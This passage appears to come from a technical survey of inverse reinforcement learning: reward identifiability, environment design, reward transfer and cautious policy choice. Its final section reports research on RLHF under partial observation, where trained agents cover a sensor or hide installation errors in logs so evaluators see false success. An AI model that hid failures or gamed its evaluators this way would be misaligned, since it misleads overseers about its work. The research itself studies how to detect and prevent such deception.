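Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who can choose only from a fixed set of environments. Their method always picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the set of rewards that still fit the observed behaviour. They prove that it needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. They tested a version of it on 10 × 10 grids in which the experimenter could build walls to make mazes. One square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward was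 0.27 on average, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. Methods that used a single maze had errors above 5.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) contrasts the aim of learning a reward for new tasks with that of earlier work, which used several environments but tried to mimic the behaviour in those environments.

#### Looking for the environment where mistakes cost most

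*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses a different rule to choose environments. The learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards. For each candidate environment, it finds the policy with the smallest expected loss relative to the best policy for the true reward. It then obtains a demonstration in the environment where this minimum loss is largest.

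Suppose a learner thinks the outcome reward and the sensor reward are equally likely. In E1 and E2, cleaning is optimal for both, so the expected loss is 0. In E3, cleaning is still the best compromise, but it loses 0.22 if the sensor reward is the true reward, so the expected loss is 0.11. Suppose the learner can also choose a version of E3 with sticky dirt, where only 10% of cleaning attempts succeed and the expected loss is 2.13. The learner therefore picks the sticky room, where an optimal person with the sensor reward covers the meter and one with the outcome reward cleans.

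If the menu contains only E1 and E2, the learner has no reason to ask for any demonstration. Kleine Buening and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because learning about rewards that affect no environment on the menu would waste the expert's time. They prove that once the largest expected loss is 0, the average of the remaining rewards gives an optimal policy in every environment on the menu, but the proof doesn't cover other environments.

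In one experiment, a maze contained three goal squares and several strips of lava, and the learner could move the obstacles. In a fixed maze, the expert went only to the nearest goal. After two demonstrations in each of three chosen mazes, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava. Three random mazes were not enough, partly because some had no route to a goal.

For larger tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues. All environments share one state-only reward, but each has its own shaping term, to keep shaping specific to one environment out of the reward. Each learner saw 50 demonstrations. They then trained new policies on the learned rewards in unseen variants of each task and scored them on a scale where random behaviour is 0 and the expert is 100.

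| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Learning from chosen environments worked better than learning from a single one in all four tasks, but better than learning from random ones in only two. The benefit of seeing several environments is clearer here than the benefit of choosing them well. In Swimmer, copying the expert's actions scored 130, more than training on any of the learned rewards. Choosing environments also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies the learner has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

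#### A guarantee, and where it stops

Kleine Buening and colleagues did not prove how many demonstrations their method needs. Villin and colleagues provide such a guarantee for soft-optimal experts and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. For each available environment, they calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in each part of the reward. A few demonstrations accurately reveal a part that produces a strong response, but no number of demonstrations will reveal a part that produces none. They attribute the lack of response to shaping and unreachable states.

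The algorithm first cycles through all the available environments, because it needs a rough estimate of the reward to identify which ones are informative. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, collects demonstrations there and updates the estimate.

After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward is at most of order 1/n in every environment on the menu, ignoring logarithmic factors. The size of the menu affects only the length of the first phase. If the learner instead kept cycling through the environments, the bound from the same analysis would grow with the size of the menu, because the learner would keep returning to environments where it has little left to learn.

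For an environment outside the menu, the bound has a second term that doesn't shrink with n. This term depends on how much behaviour in the new environment responds to parts of the reward that can't be learned from any environment on the menu. If the menu is E1 and E2 and the new environment is E3, the reward in *covered* is such a part. Doubling the number of demonstrations would roughly halve the first term but leave the second unchanged. Only a different menu can reduce the second term, so a better selection rule wouldn't make it smaller.

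In experiments with 100 random mazes, Villin and colleagues found that active selection without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. The two-phase version caught up after about 60. After 100 demonstrations from menus of ten, they also tested the learned rewards in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

| How the learner chose environments | Menu of evenly diverse environments | Menu of unevenly diverse environments |
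|---|---|---|
| Active selection only | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the menu | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Choosing which environments to observe matters most when some are nearly redundant and others are unusual. When all are about equally different, active selection visits them almost evenly, so cycling through them works nearly as well. The version with the best results lacks the guarantee, which Villin and colleagues take as a sign that their first phase is longer than necessary. All these environments were small, with at most 49 states, and the learner knew how random the expert's behaviour was.

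The active learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal, a kind that Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed as uninformative. In these mazes, a soft-optimal expert wanders evenly through the open squares, which shows that none of those squares is worth more than another. An expert who gave up would reveal much less, so how informative these mazes are depends on the model of the expert.

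A menu's blind spots depend on the dynamics and the features but not on the expert's reward, so a designer can find them before she collects any demonstrations. She can then check whether they matter in any new environment whose dynamics she can write down. For E3, she only has to notice that v appears in the covering row there and not in E1 or E2. If she hasn't realised that anyone could cover the meter, *covered* won't be among her states, and she won't find the problem this way.

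## What can a partly identified reward guarantee in a new environment?

Behaviour in E1 and E2 places no constraint on the reward in *covered*. If the next room also has a jammed cover, this doesn't matter, because the robot can't get from a dirty room to *covered* there either. Every reward that fits the behaviour in E1 and E2 then leads to the same behaviour in the new room. A designer who knows where she will use a reward may therefore not need to identify it fully.

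Rolland and colleagues say that two environments generalise to a third if every reward that fits soft-optimal behaviour in the first two also produces the right soft-optimal policy in the third. They prove that this happens exactly when we would learn nothing more about the reward by watching another person in the third environment. The two conditions are equivalent because that person's behaviour rules out one of the remaining rewards if and only if a robot trained on that reward would behave differently from the person.

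The test compares the rank with and without the third environment. Adding that environment introduces |S| unknowns, one for each state (three in the room). If the rank rises by exactly |S|, the new equations only fix the new unknowns, so the first two environments generalise to the third. If the rank rises by more, behaviour in the third environment also depends on something that the first two did not determine.

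| Observed | New environment | Rank before | Rank after | Generalises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 and E2 | Cleaning works 10% of the time, cover jammed | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| E1 and E2 | E3 | 4 | 8 | No |
| E2 and E3 | E3 with a cover that stays on half the time | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| E2 and E3 | E1 | 4 | 8 | No |

The problem in the last row is the cleaning, since nobody can cover the meter in E1. Cleaning works 80% of the time in both E2 and E3, so the learned reward can contain stored shaping that is right only for that success rate. For example, with a potential of −20 in *clean*, the stored reward is −14.4 for each attempt at cleaning and 3 for each step in a clean room. This fits the behaviour in E2 and E3, but at E1's different success rate it makes cleaning worth −1.64, so the robot waits.

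A related result covers changes in the discount. Suppose we watch two people with different discounts in one environment, where one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others (the order of multiplication doesn't matter). Then the rewards that fit both people give the right behaviour in that environment at any other discount. Waiting changes nothing in the room, so its matrix is the identity, which commutes with every matrix. Watching a patient and an impatient person in E1 is therefore enough to find the right behaviour there at any discount, even though we learn nothing about *covered* from them.

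In experiments, Rolland and colleagues also found that a reward can transfer without being identified. In their windy grid, observing four agents in different winds did not determine the reward, but a policy trained on a reward that fitted all four was optimal under a new mix of winds. In the investment model, data from two firms facing productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict the behaviour of a firm facing shocks of size 0.6. The data can't show how much an agent likes a north wind or a productive year, but this doesn't affect which policy is optimal because no agent in these environments can influence either.

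### Measuring how much two environments differ

The designer can use this test only if she can specify the new environment exactly. If she knows only that its dynamics may differ from the old ones in any direction, however slightly, exact transfer requires identifying the reward up to a constant. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) cite their earlier proof of this result, then ask what a designer can guarantee if she accepts a small loss.

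They also drop the assumption that the learner knows the observed policies perfectly, because the rank test can mislead a learner with limited data. Their example has two states and two actions, and the true reward is 1 for each step in the second state. In one environment the actions have no effect, and in the other a single action has a very slight effect. This pair of environments passes the rank test, but a learner could recover the opposite reward, −1 for each step in the second state, and both observed people would still look almost optimal. In a third environment, where actions do control the state, a robot with this reward would seek the first state when it should seek the second.

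As an alternative to the rank, they use principal angles. For each environment, the changes to r(s, a) that have no effect on soft-optimal behaviour form a subspace, like a plane through the origin but with one dimension per state. Principal angles measure how far two such subspaces tilt from each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect in any environment, so the first angle is always zero. The second is zero exactly when the two environments fail the rank test.

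| Pair | Second angle | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|
| E1 and E2 | 0° | 4.5° |
| E1 and E3 | 3.5° | 66.5° |
| E2 and E3 | 0° | 66.1° |

A larger second angle gives a tighter guarantee to a designer who learns from both environments. If the two observed people are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, the loss from using that reward in any environment is at most a constant times ε / sin²(θ/2), where θ is the second angle. For E1 and E3, 1 / sin²(θ/2) is about 1,100. The constant can also be enormous. In the room, with rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 1, one of its factors exceeds 10¹⁴. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that this worst-case bound may be loose. In their windy grid, transfer improved as stronger wind increased the second angle between the two observed environments.

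A designer who learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another has a stronger guarantee when the largest angle is small. With perfect data, her loss is at most a constant times D² sin²θ, where θ is now the largest angle and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards she considers possible. By this measure, E2 is close to E1, and E3 is far from both. The proofs assume that every policy visits every state, so some runs in the room would have to start with the meter already covered.

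This guarantee for small changes is compatible with the theorems of Skalse and Abate, in which even the slightest change can make a learned reward as wrong as possible, because those theorems allow rewards of any size, whereas D limits the size here. Suppose a designer watches a soft-optimal person who has the outcome reward act in E1, and wants an optimal robot for a room where cleaning works less often and the cover is still jammed.

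| Rewards she considers possible | Every reward that fits makes the robot clean if |
|---|---|
| Between −10 and 10 | more than 39% of attempts succeed |
| Between −100 and 100 | more than 49% succeed |
| Any size | at least 50% succeed, as in E1 |

With a limit on size, there is some room for change, and it shrinks as the limit grows.

The classes of reward also differ in that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only rewards over states and actions, which rules out successor redistribution. The STARC distance measures error relative to how much is at stake in the environment, while their loss measures it in units of reward, so an error can be large by the first measure and small by the second.

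The same reasoning applies to the cover. Suppose the designer knows that every other reward matches the outcome reward. If the cover in E2 stayed on 1% of the time, covering would be the best policy only if *covered* were worth more than about 10.6 per step. In E3, where the cover always stays on, the threshold is 0.98. The sensor reward assigns 1 to *covered*, which is below the first threshold but above the second, so it is harmless in this version of E2 and harmful in E3. To use a learned reward in this version of E2, the designer only has to rule out values of *covered* above about 10.6.

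### What economists can predict without knowing preferences

Economists face this problem whenever they predict how people will respond to a new policy. Lucas's critique gave them a reason to estimate preferences, but in the standard models, called dynamic discrete choice models, many different preferences explain the same choices. These models add random shocks to the payoffs (rewards), and with the usual shock distribution they predict the same behaviour as a soft-optimal policy.

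*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which predictions are the same for every payoff function that fits the data.

| Change | Can observed behaviour predict the response? |
|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to some payoffs | Yes |
| Removing an action without affecting the states or the other actions | Yes |
| Multiplying the payoffs of different actions by different factors | No |
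| Adding an action | Only if its payoffs and effects combine those of existing actions in the right way |
| Changing the transition probabilities | Only in special cases |

The first row is easy to check in E1. Suppose the robot's owner subtracts 1 from each person's reward for every attempt at cleaning. The person who wants a clean room and the person who enjoys scrubbing both reduce their attempts from 67% of steps to 61%. Their rewards differ by a shaping term averaged over E1's dynamics, and subtracting the same amount from both leaves that difference unchanged. If the owner instead doubles each person's reward for an attempt, the first person still gets 0, while the second gets 9 and scrubs more.

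This distinction matters in real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied American landowners who decide whether to plant crops. An earlier model by Scott had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero, because they could not be inferred from behaviour alone. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used land resale prices as additional evidence and rejected this assumption. The old and new models still gave the same prediction of how land use responds to a lasting change in crop returns, which is an identified prediction. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax.

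Setting the payoffs of one baseline action to zero is a common way to choose among the preferences that fit. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) warns that in dynamic models this biases predictions about new transition probabilities and new discounts. In E1, setting the reward for waiting to zero in every state turns the outcome reward into the scrubbing reward.

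Assumptions about the form of the payoffs can make it possible to predict how people would respond to more kinds of change. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider payoffs made up of an unknown fixed part and an unknown weight on some measured quantity, such as market returns. If people can't influence the market and its conditions vary enough, their behaviour is enough to predict how they would respond to a more volatile market. Their response to a change in what their own actions do, such as a loose cover, still can't be predicted except in special cases.

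When economists can't make a single prediction, they can still try to narrow the range. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues find that behaviour determines the answers to only a narrow set of counterfactual questions, and they study how much can be learned from it about the rest.

### Choosing a policy when several rewards remain

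Suppose a designer has data from E1 and E2 and has to deploy a robot in E3. The data don't determine the reward in *covered*, so she needs a rule for choosing a policy without knowing that reward.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed an early answer in their 2017 paper *Inverse Reward Design*. Their robot treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what she wants. It assumes she chose that reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind, and from this it infers how probable each candidate for the true reward is. It then plans cautiously, for example by maximising the return under the worst of several likely candidates. In their main example, the designer writes a reward for maps without lava. Her reward gives no evidence about whether she likes or dislikes lava, so the robot avoids it.

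If the designer wrote the sensor reward for E2, the outcome reward would explain her choice just as well, because both make the robot clean there. The robot therefore keeps both as candidates. In E3, cleaning earns the same return under both rewards, but covering earns nothing under the outcome reward, so the cautious robot cleans.

Instead of maximising the worst-case return, a cautious designer could minimise the largest shortfall from the best possible return under any candidate (minimax regret), or maximise the average return over the candidates. The table shows what an optimal robot does in E3 under each of the three rules if the designer knows every reward except the one in *covered*, for which she knows only a range. The average treats every value in the range as equally likely.

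| Possible reward per step in *covered* | Best worst-case return | Smallest worst-case loss | Best average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Clean | Cover in 2% of runs | Clean |
| −10 to 10 | Clean | Cover in 45% of runs | Clean |
| 0 to 10 | Clean | Cover in 90% of runs | Cover |

Under minimax regret, the robot covers the meter so often because a missed opportunity counts as a loss. If *covered* might be worth 10 per step, a robot that always cleans might be giving up 81. Randomising limits the loss whether or not *covered* is valuable. A designer who thinks of minimax regret as the cautious choice could be badly surprised by how often the robot covers the meter, especially if she picked the range of possible values for convenience.

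A robot that maximises its worst-case return never covers the meter here, but it would also avoid good things it has never seen. Suppose the third action in E3 switched on a self-cleaning mode worth 10 per step. If the designer's data leave open the possibility that this mode is worthless, the robot will never use it and will earn 8.78 instead of 90.

#### Averaging the candidates

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider minimax regret too conservative and generally hard to compute. They also point out that it needs a limit on the size of the rewards, because without one the worst-case loss is infinite. They say it is unclear how the choice of limit biases the result. They prefer to minimise the average loss over the candidate rewards.

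Minimizing average regret over the candidate rewards is much easier, because it only requires planning with a single reward, the average of all the candidates, called the centroid. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over the candidates equals its return under the centroid. The best possible return under each candidate doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't affect how policies compare.

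The average depends on how the designer weights the candidates. Designers commonly treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies before any data arrive, because those policies are optimal for a larger share of the rewards. They instead limit the values and advantages that a reward produces in the original environment, which gives every deterministic policy in that environment the same weight. The average then has a simple formula for each of three models of the person.

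If the person is optimal and always picks the same action in a given state, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to that action and 0 to the others. In an unvisited state, their algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions. A robot with this reward in E3 can earn 1 on every step by doing what the person did, for a return of 10. Covering earns 0 on the first step and 1/3 on each of the other nine, for a return of 3, so the robot cleans.

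If the person is soft-optimal, the centroid is log π(a | s), which in E1 is the short-sighted reward. A soft-optimal robot with this reward would keep trying the cover as often as the person did, but Lazzati and Metelli plan without the entropy bonus. Their robot cleans in E3, where cleaning has a return of −10.1 and covering has −11.7. It does so because the person chose that action more often, not because a clean room has a higher reward than a covered meter, since the reward is −1.10 per step in both *clean* and *covered*.

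They prove that planning with the centroid is optimal for the person's true reward in the original environment. In a new environment, the policy minimises the average loss under weights they chose, and they don't claim that real people's rewards follow these weights. They simulated reversing the direction of every movement in a small grid, and the resulting policies mostly tried to repeat the person's actions in the states the person had visited.

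#### Searching for the environment where a policy fails

Minimax regret can also take the worst case over environments instead of rewards. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use this version to mitigate goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They assume the designer can train in the environments where the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour, and that she has a reliable reward for the right goal there.

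Ordinary training can fail even under these assumptions if such environments are rare. Suppose 1% of the training rooms are E3 and the rest are E2. A robot that cleans in E2 and covers in E3 loses 8.78 in each E3 room, or 0.09 on average across all rooms, and training may stop before correcting such a small loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever these environments are rarer than the training tolerance (with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1), a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal.

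In their method, an adversary chooses the training environments to maximize the agent's loss. It would keep picking E3 until the robot stopped covering. They prove that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case loss is also within ε of optimal under any mix of the available environments, provided the policy can observe which environment it is in.

They tested this on a simulated mouse that had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that learned to go to the corner would usually find it. With ordinary training, the mouse learned this wrong goal unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. All the adversarial methods worked at 1%. The best one, which was given the highest possible return in each maze, worked in all three tasks at every nonzero proportion they tried, down to 0.001%. With only an estimate of that return, the same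 method did worse than ordinary training in a harder task with keys and chests. The adversary must also be able to find environments where the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior. One version worked even when the original training mazes included none of these, but only if the adversary's random edits could move the cheese out of the corner.

In the meter example, if the robot gets the outcome reward in E3, the adversary trains it to clean. If it gets the sensor reward there, always cleaning loses the robot a little reward in E3 and none in E1 or E2, so the adversary would pick E3 and train the robot to cover the meter.

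#### Fixing one reward in advance

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) removes the ambiguity at the start with an anchor, which fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. For example, a designer might declare that waiting is worth 0 in every state. Only one reward then fits the behaviour, and the remaining problem is statistical. The paper uses "minimax" to mean a way of solving equations, not caution about the reward.

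The obvious procedure learns this reward from the old environment and then plans in the new one, but any error in the learned reward carries over into the planning. Hao and colleagues solve the equations for both steps together, which cancels the main effect of this error but not the effect of errors in the estimated dynamics. In a simulator of sepsis treatment with 2,500 episodes of expert behaviour, their method reduced the mean squared error in the estimated values of states from 83.4 to 6.7. The resulting policy improved much less, with its loss falling from 0.171 to 0.168.

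In the room, the anchor decides what happens to the meter. Suppose the data come from E1 and include some steps in *covered*.

| Declared reward for waiting in *dirty*, *clean*, *covered* | Reward the method recovers | Best policy in E3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Scrubbing reward | Clean |
| 0, 1, 0 | Outcome reward | Clean |
| 0, 1, 1 | Sensor reward | Cover |

All three rewards fit the data perfectly. More data and better estimation would bring the designer closer to whichever reward she had already picked.

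#### When the true reward is not a candidate

Rules that choose among candidate rewards protect the designer only if the true reward is one of the candidates. A designer who assumes that people care only about the meter's reading has excluded the outcome reward, and choosing cautiously among the remaining candidates does not restore it.

A wrong assumption about the person can exclude the true reward too. Suppose a person with the outcome reward works in E1 and then in E3, but doesn't realise that the cover has come loose, so they still try it as often as they wait. The designer assumes they know it is loose. Behaviour in these two environments determines the reward up to a constant, so she infers a single candidate, in which *covered* is worth 0.79 per step more than a dirty room, although the difference is 0 for the person.

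In E3 this error does no harm, because covering is worth only 7.1 under her reward and cleaning is worth 8.78. But if the dirt gets stickier and cleaning works only 10% of the time, its value falls to 4.74, and the robot covers the meter. Worst-case return, minimax regret and averaging would all lead to the same choice, since only one reward is left to consider.

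## What if all the feedback passes through the sensor?

A person's behaviour in E3 separates the outcome reward from the sensor reward because the person can see whether the meter is covered. Suppose instead that an evaluator sits in another building, sees only the meter's readings, and judges which of two runs went better. A run with a covered meter gives her the same readings as a run with a clean room, no matter how often the robot covers the meter or how many runs she judges. Adding more environments like E3 doesn't help, because she still can't tell whether the meter is covered.

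This happened in a 2017 experiment, described in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The human evaluators, watching on video, sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they gave good marks to the wrong behaviour.

### Learning how good a run looks

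*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models on people's judgements. In its model, the trained policy has access to the full state, but the evaluator sees only a sequence of observations. From these she forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each sequence of states that might have happened. She then compares two runs by their average returns under this belief. Her comparisons have the same kind of noise as those of the noisy judge who sees everything.

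A small version of E3 shows what goes wrong. Each run has two steps and starts in a dirty room, and the evaluator wants the room to be clean. Whenever the meter changes to "clean", she thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot covered it.

| What happens | Meter readings | True return | Return as it looks to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room stays dirty | dirty, dirty | 0 | 0 |
| The room becomes clean | dirty, clean | 0.9 | 0.81 |
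| The robot covers the meter | dirty, clean | 0 | 0.81 |

Standard training assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it credits each run with the return in the last column. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation and the comparisons are unlimited, the policy with the highest learned return is the one whose runs look best to her. In the room, the learned returns equal the sensor reward's returns multiplied by 0.9. Covering the meter has a learned return of 0.81, while cleaning has 0.65 because it fails 20% of the time. The robot therefore covers the meter and earns a true return of 0 instead of the 0.72 it would earn by cleaning.

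A more suspicious evaluator wouldn't change this. If she put the chance of a covered meter at 60%, she would value a clean reading less, but covering the meter would still be the surer way to get one. For suspicion to help, it would have to depend on what the robot does. Lang and colleagues show that if she knew the robot's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, her average judgement of that policy would be correct, though they describe this case as unrealistic. For example, she would give no credit for a clean reading from a robot that she knew always covers the meter.

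### Hiding failures and proving successes

Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways the resulting policy can go wrong, both defined by comparison with a truly optimal policy. For each run, the overestimation error is the amount by which the evaluator's judgement exceeds the true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the optimal policy and has a higher average overestimation error. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the optimal policy but also a lower true return. An example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the two of them have no time left to plan what comes next.

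Their main theorem is that at least one of these must occur whenever training replaces an optimal policy that doesn't look best with a suboptimal one that does. This follows because a policy's apparent return equals its true return plus its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. If the new policy looks better but is worse, overestimation error must have risen or underestimation error must have fallen.

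The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without first learning a separate reward.

#### Two installation tasks

The paper gives two examples in which an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only a log. In one, the agent has installed graphics drivers and can either stop or try to install CUDA, a set of tools that needs those drivers. If it tries, it can install CUDA normally, so that the log shows any error, or add an instruction that discards error messages. If it discards the messages and the installation fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped.

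Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and an evaluator who sees no message about CUDA thinks a hidden failure and a deliberate stop are equally likely. Suppose she also dislikes hidden failures slightly more than visible ones.

| What the agent does | True expected return | As it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

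Training on her judgements makes the agent hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. With these rewards, it would show errors instead if she thought more than five sixths of silent logs concealed a failure.

Too much suspicion can also do harm. If only 10% of attempts succeed, the agent should stop, which gives a return of 1. But if the evaluator thinks that 90% of silent logs conceal a failure, stopping looks worth −4.4 and a visible attempt looks worth −2.5. In this case of overjustification, the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail, only because a visible attempt looks better to the evaluator than silence.

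In the other example, the agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a package for numerical work. A normal installation logs a message only if it fails, so no message means either that it succeeded or that the agent never tried. The agent can also ask for a detailed log, which shows whether the installation succeeded but which the evaluator finds tiresome.

When half of all attempts succeed, the true return is 3 for the quiet installation, 2.5 for the detailed one, and 1 for stopping. Yet standard training never picks the quiet installation, because stopping always looks better to the evaluator: it produces the same silent log as a quiet success without risking an error message. The agent stops if the evaluator trusts silent logs, and installs NumPy with the detailed log if she distrusts them.

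### What remains when her beliefs are known

The problems so far arise partly because the learner has the wrong model of the evaluator. Suppose instead that the learner knows exactly what she believes after every sequence of observations. Lang and colleagues use two matrices to determine how much the learner can then infer from her comparisons.

The matrix Γ turns rewards into returns. It has a row for each possible run and a column for each state, and each entry is the discounted number of steps that the run spends in that state. In the two-step room, Γ is:

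| Run | *dirty* | *clean* | *covered* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays dirty | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Becomes clean | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Becomes covered | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The matrix B turns returns into the evaluator's judgements. It has a row for each sequence of readings, which contains her beliefs about the run behind it:

| Readings | Stays dirty | Becomes clean | Becomes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirty, dirty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
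| dirty, clean | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A change to the returns is invisible if B turns it into zeros. Such changes form the kernel of B, written ker B. The change must also come from some reward on states, which means that it must lie in the image of Γ, written im Γ. The theorem of Lang and colleagues is that her comparisons determine the returns up to a constant and any element of

ker B ∩ im Γ.

One such change in the room lowers the reward in *clean* by 1 and raises the reward in *covered* by 9. It changes the returns of the two runs by −0.9 and +8.1, and their average under her belief is 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.1 × 8.1 = 0. Adding a tenth of this change to the outcome reward gives 0.9 in both *clean* and *covered*, which is the scaled sensor reward again. Adding the whole change gives 0 in *clean* and 9 in *covered*, which fits an evaluator who wants only a covered meter. That evaluator would make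 the same comparisons as one with the outcome reward or one with the scaled sensor reward.

Lang and colleagues contrast this ambiguity with potential shaping, which leaves the reward ambiguous but not the optimal policy. The ambiguity they describe is in the returns and can change the optimal policy. They write that it "reflects genuine missing information about the intentions of the human".

#### When the ambiguity vanishes

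The image of Γ matters because it links different runs. Suppose runs in the room have three steps, and the evaluator becomes more suspicious if the first attempt fails. She thinks there is a 10% chance of a covered meter if the reading changes after the first step, and a 30% chance if it changes after the second. With the outcome reward, each step with a clean reading is then worth 0.9 to her in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Let c and v be the rewards in *clean* and *covered*, with *dirty* set to 0. The learner can solve

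0.9c + 0.1v = 0.9

0.7c + 0.3v = 0.7

and finds c = 1 and v = 0. It recovers the outcome reward although the evaluator never knows whether the meter is covered. An evaluator with the scaled sensor reward would value a clean reading at 0.9 in both cases. The method works because the reward in *covered* is the same whenever the robot gets there, while her suspicion differs. If her suspicion were always 10%, the two equations would be identical and the ambiguity would return.

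The NumPy example has no ambiguity for a similar reason. A silent log mixes the returns from stopping and from a quiet success, but the learner can work out the return from stopping using logs that the evaluator reads correctly. It takes the return from installing Python and then failing with NumPy, subtracts the return from failing with NumPy without Python, and adds the return from doing nothing, which gives 0 − (−1) + 0 = 1 with the rewards in the example. If the evaluator values a silent log at 5.5 and believes 90% of such logs mean success, a quiet success must be worth 6.

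This doesn't work in the CUDA example. When an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The rewards for these two kinds of success affect no other log, so the learner can work out only their average. If the evaluator considers both kinds equally likely, her judgements fit a reward of 10 for each, but they also fit 0 when the agent would have shown an error and 20 when it would have hidden one. An agent with the second pair of rewards hides its errors, even though the learner has modelled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

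Lang and colleagues tested both methods on simulated evaluators. The standard method assumed full observation, and the belief-aware method used the correct matrix B.

| Task and chance of success | How she reads a silent log | Standard method | Belief-aware method | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Show errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Show errors | Stop | Stop |
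| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Detailed log | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |

The belief-aware method found the best policy in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the second row to luck, because the theory predicts that an ambiguity remains there too. The experiment therefore supports the theory only in the two NumPy cases, in tiny environments where the researchers specified the evaluator's beliefs themselves.

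A correct model of the evaluator can even lead to worse choices. In another example from the same paper, an agent chooses once among three actions, two of which look the same to the evaluator. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for each of those two and 2 for the third. Standard training assigns the two their average, 1, and correctly picks the third. A learner that correctly models the evaluator's belief that the two are equally likely could instead assign them 5 and −3, which have the same average, and pick the one it scored 5, whose true reward is 1.

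Noise in what she observes is much less of a problem. Lang and colleagues give an example with two actions worth −1 and 2, where the evaluator sees the wrong action a third of the time and allows for this. The two observations are worth (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 2 = 0 and (1/3) × (−1) + (2/3) × 2 = 1 to her. If the learner knows how often she errs, it can solve these equations to recover the true difference of 3, even without knowing what she saw on any particular occasion. It couldn't do this if the camera were unable to distinguish the two actions, because her judgements would then depend only on their average value.

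### How well must the learner know her beliefs?

Nobody can write down a real evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in B causes an error in the inferred returns that is at most proportional to it, though the constant of proportionality can be large.

A small error about the evaluator's suspicion matters more when her earlier and later suspicions are closer together. In the three-step room, suppose the learner thinks that her later suspicion is 32% when it is really 30%. It then infers a reward of 0.08 in *covered*, close to the true 0. If her two suspicions were instead 10% and 12%, and the learner took the second to be 14%, it would infer 0.45.

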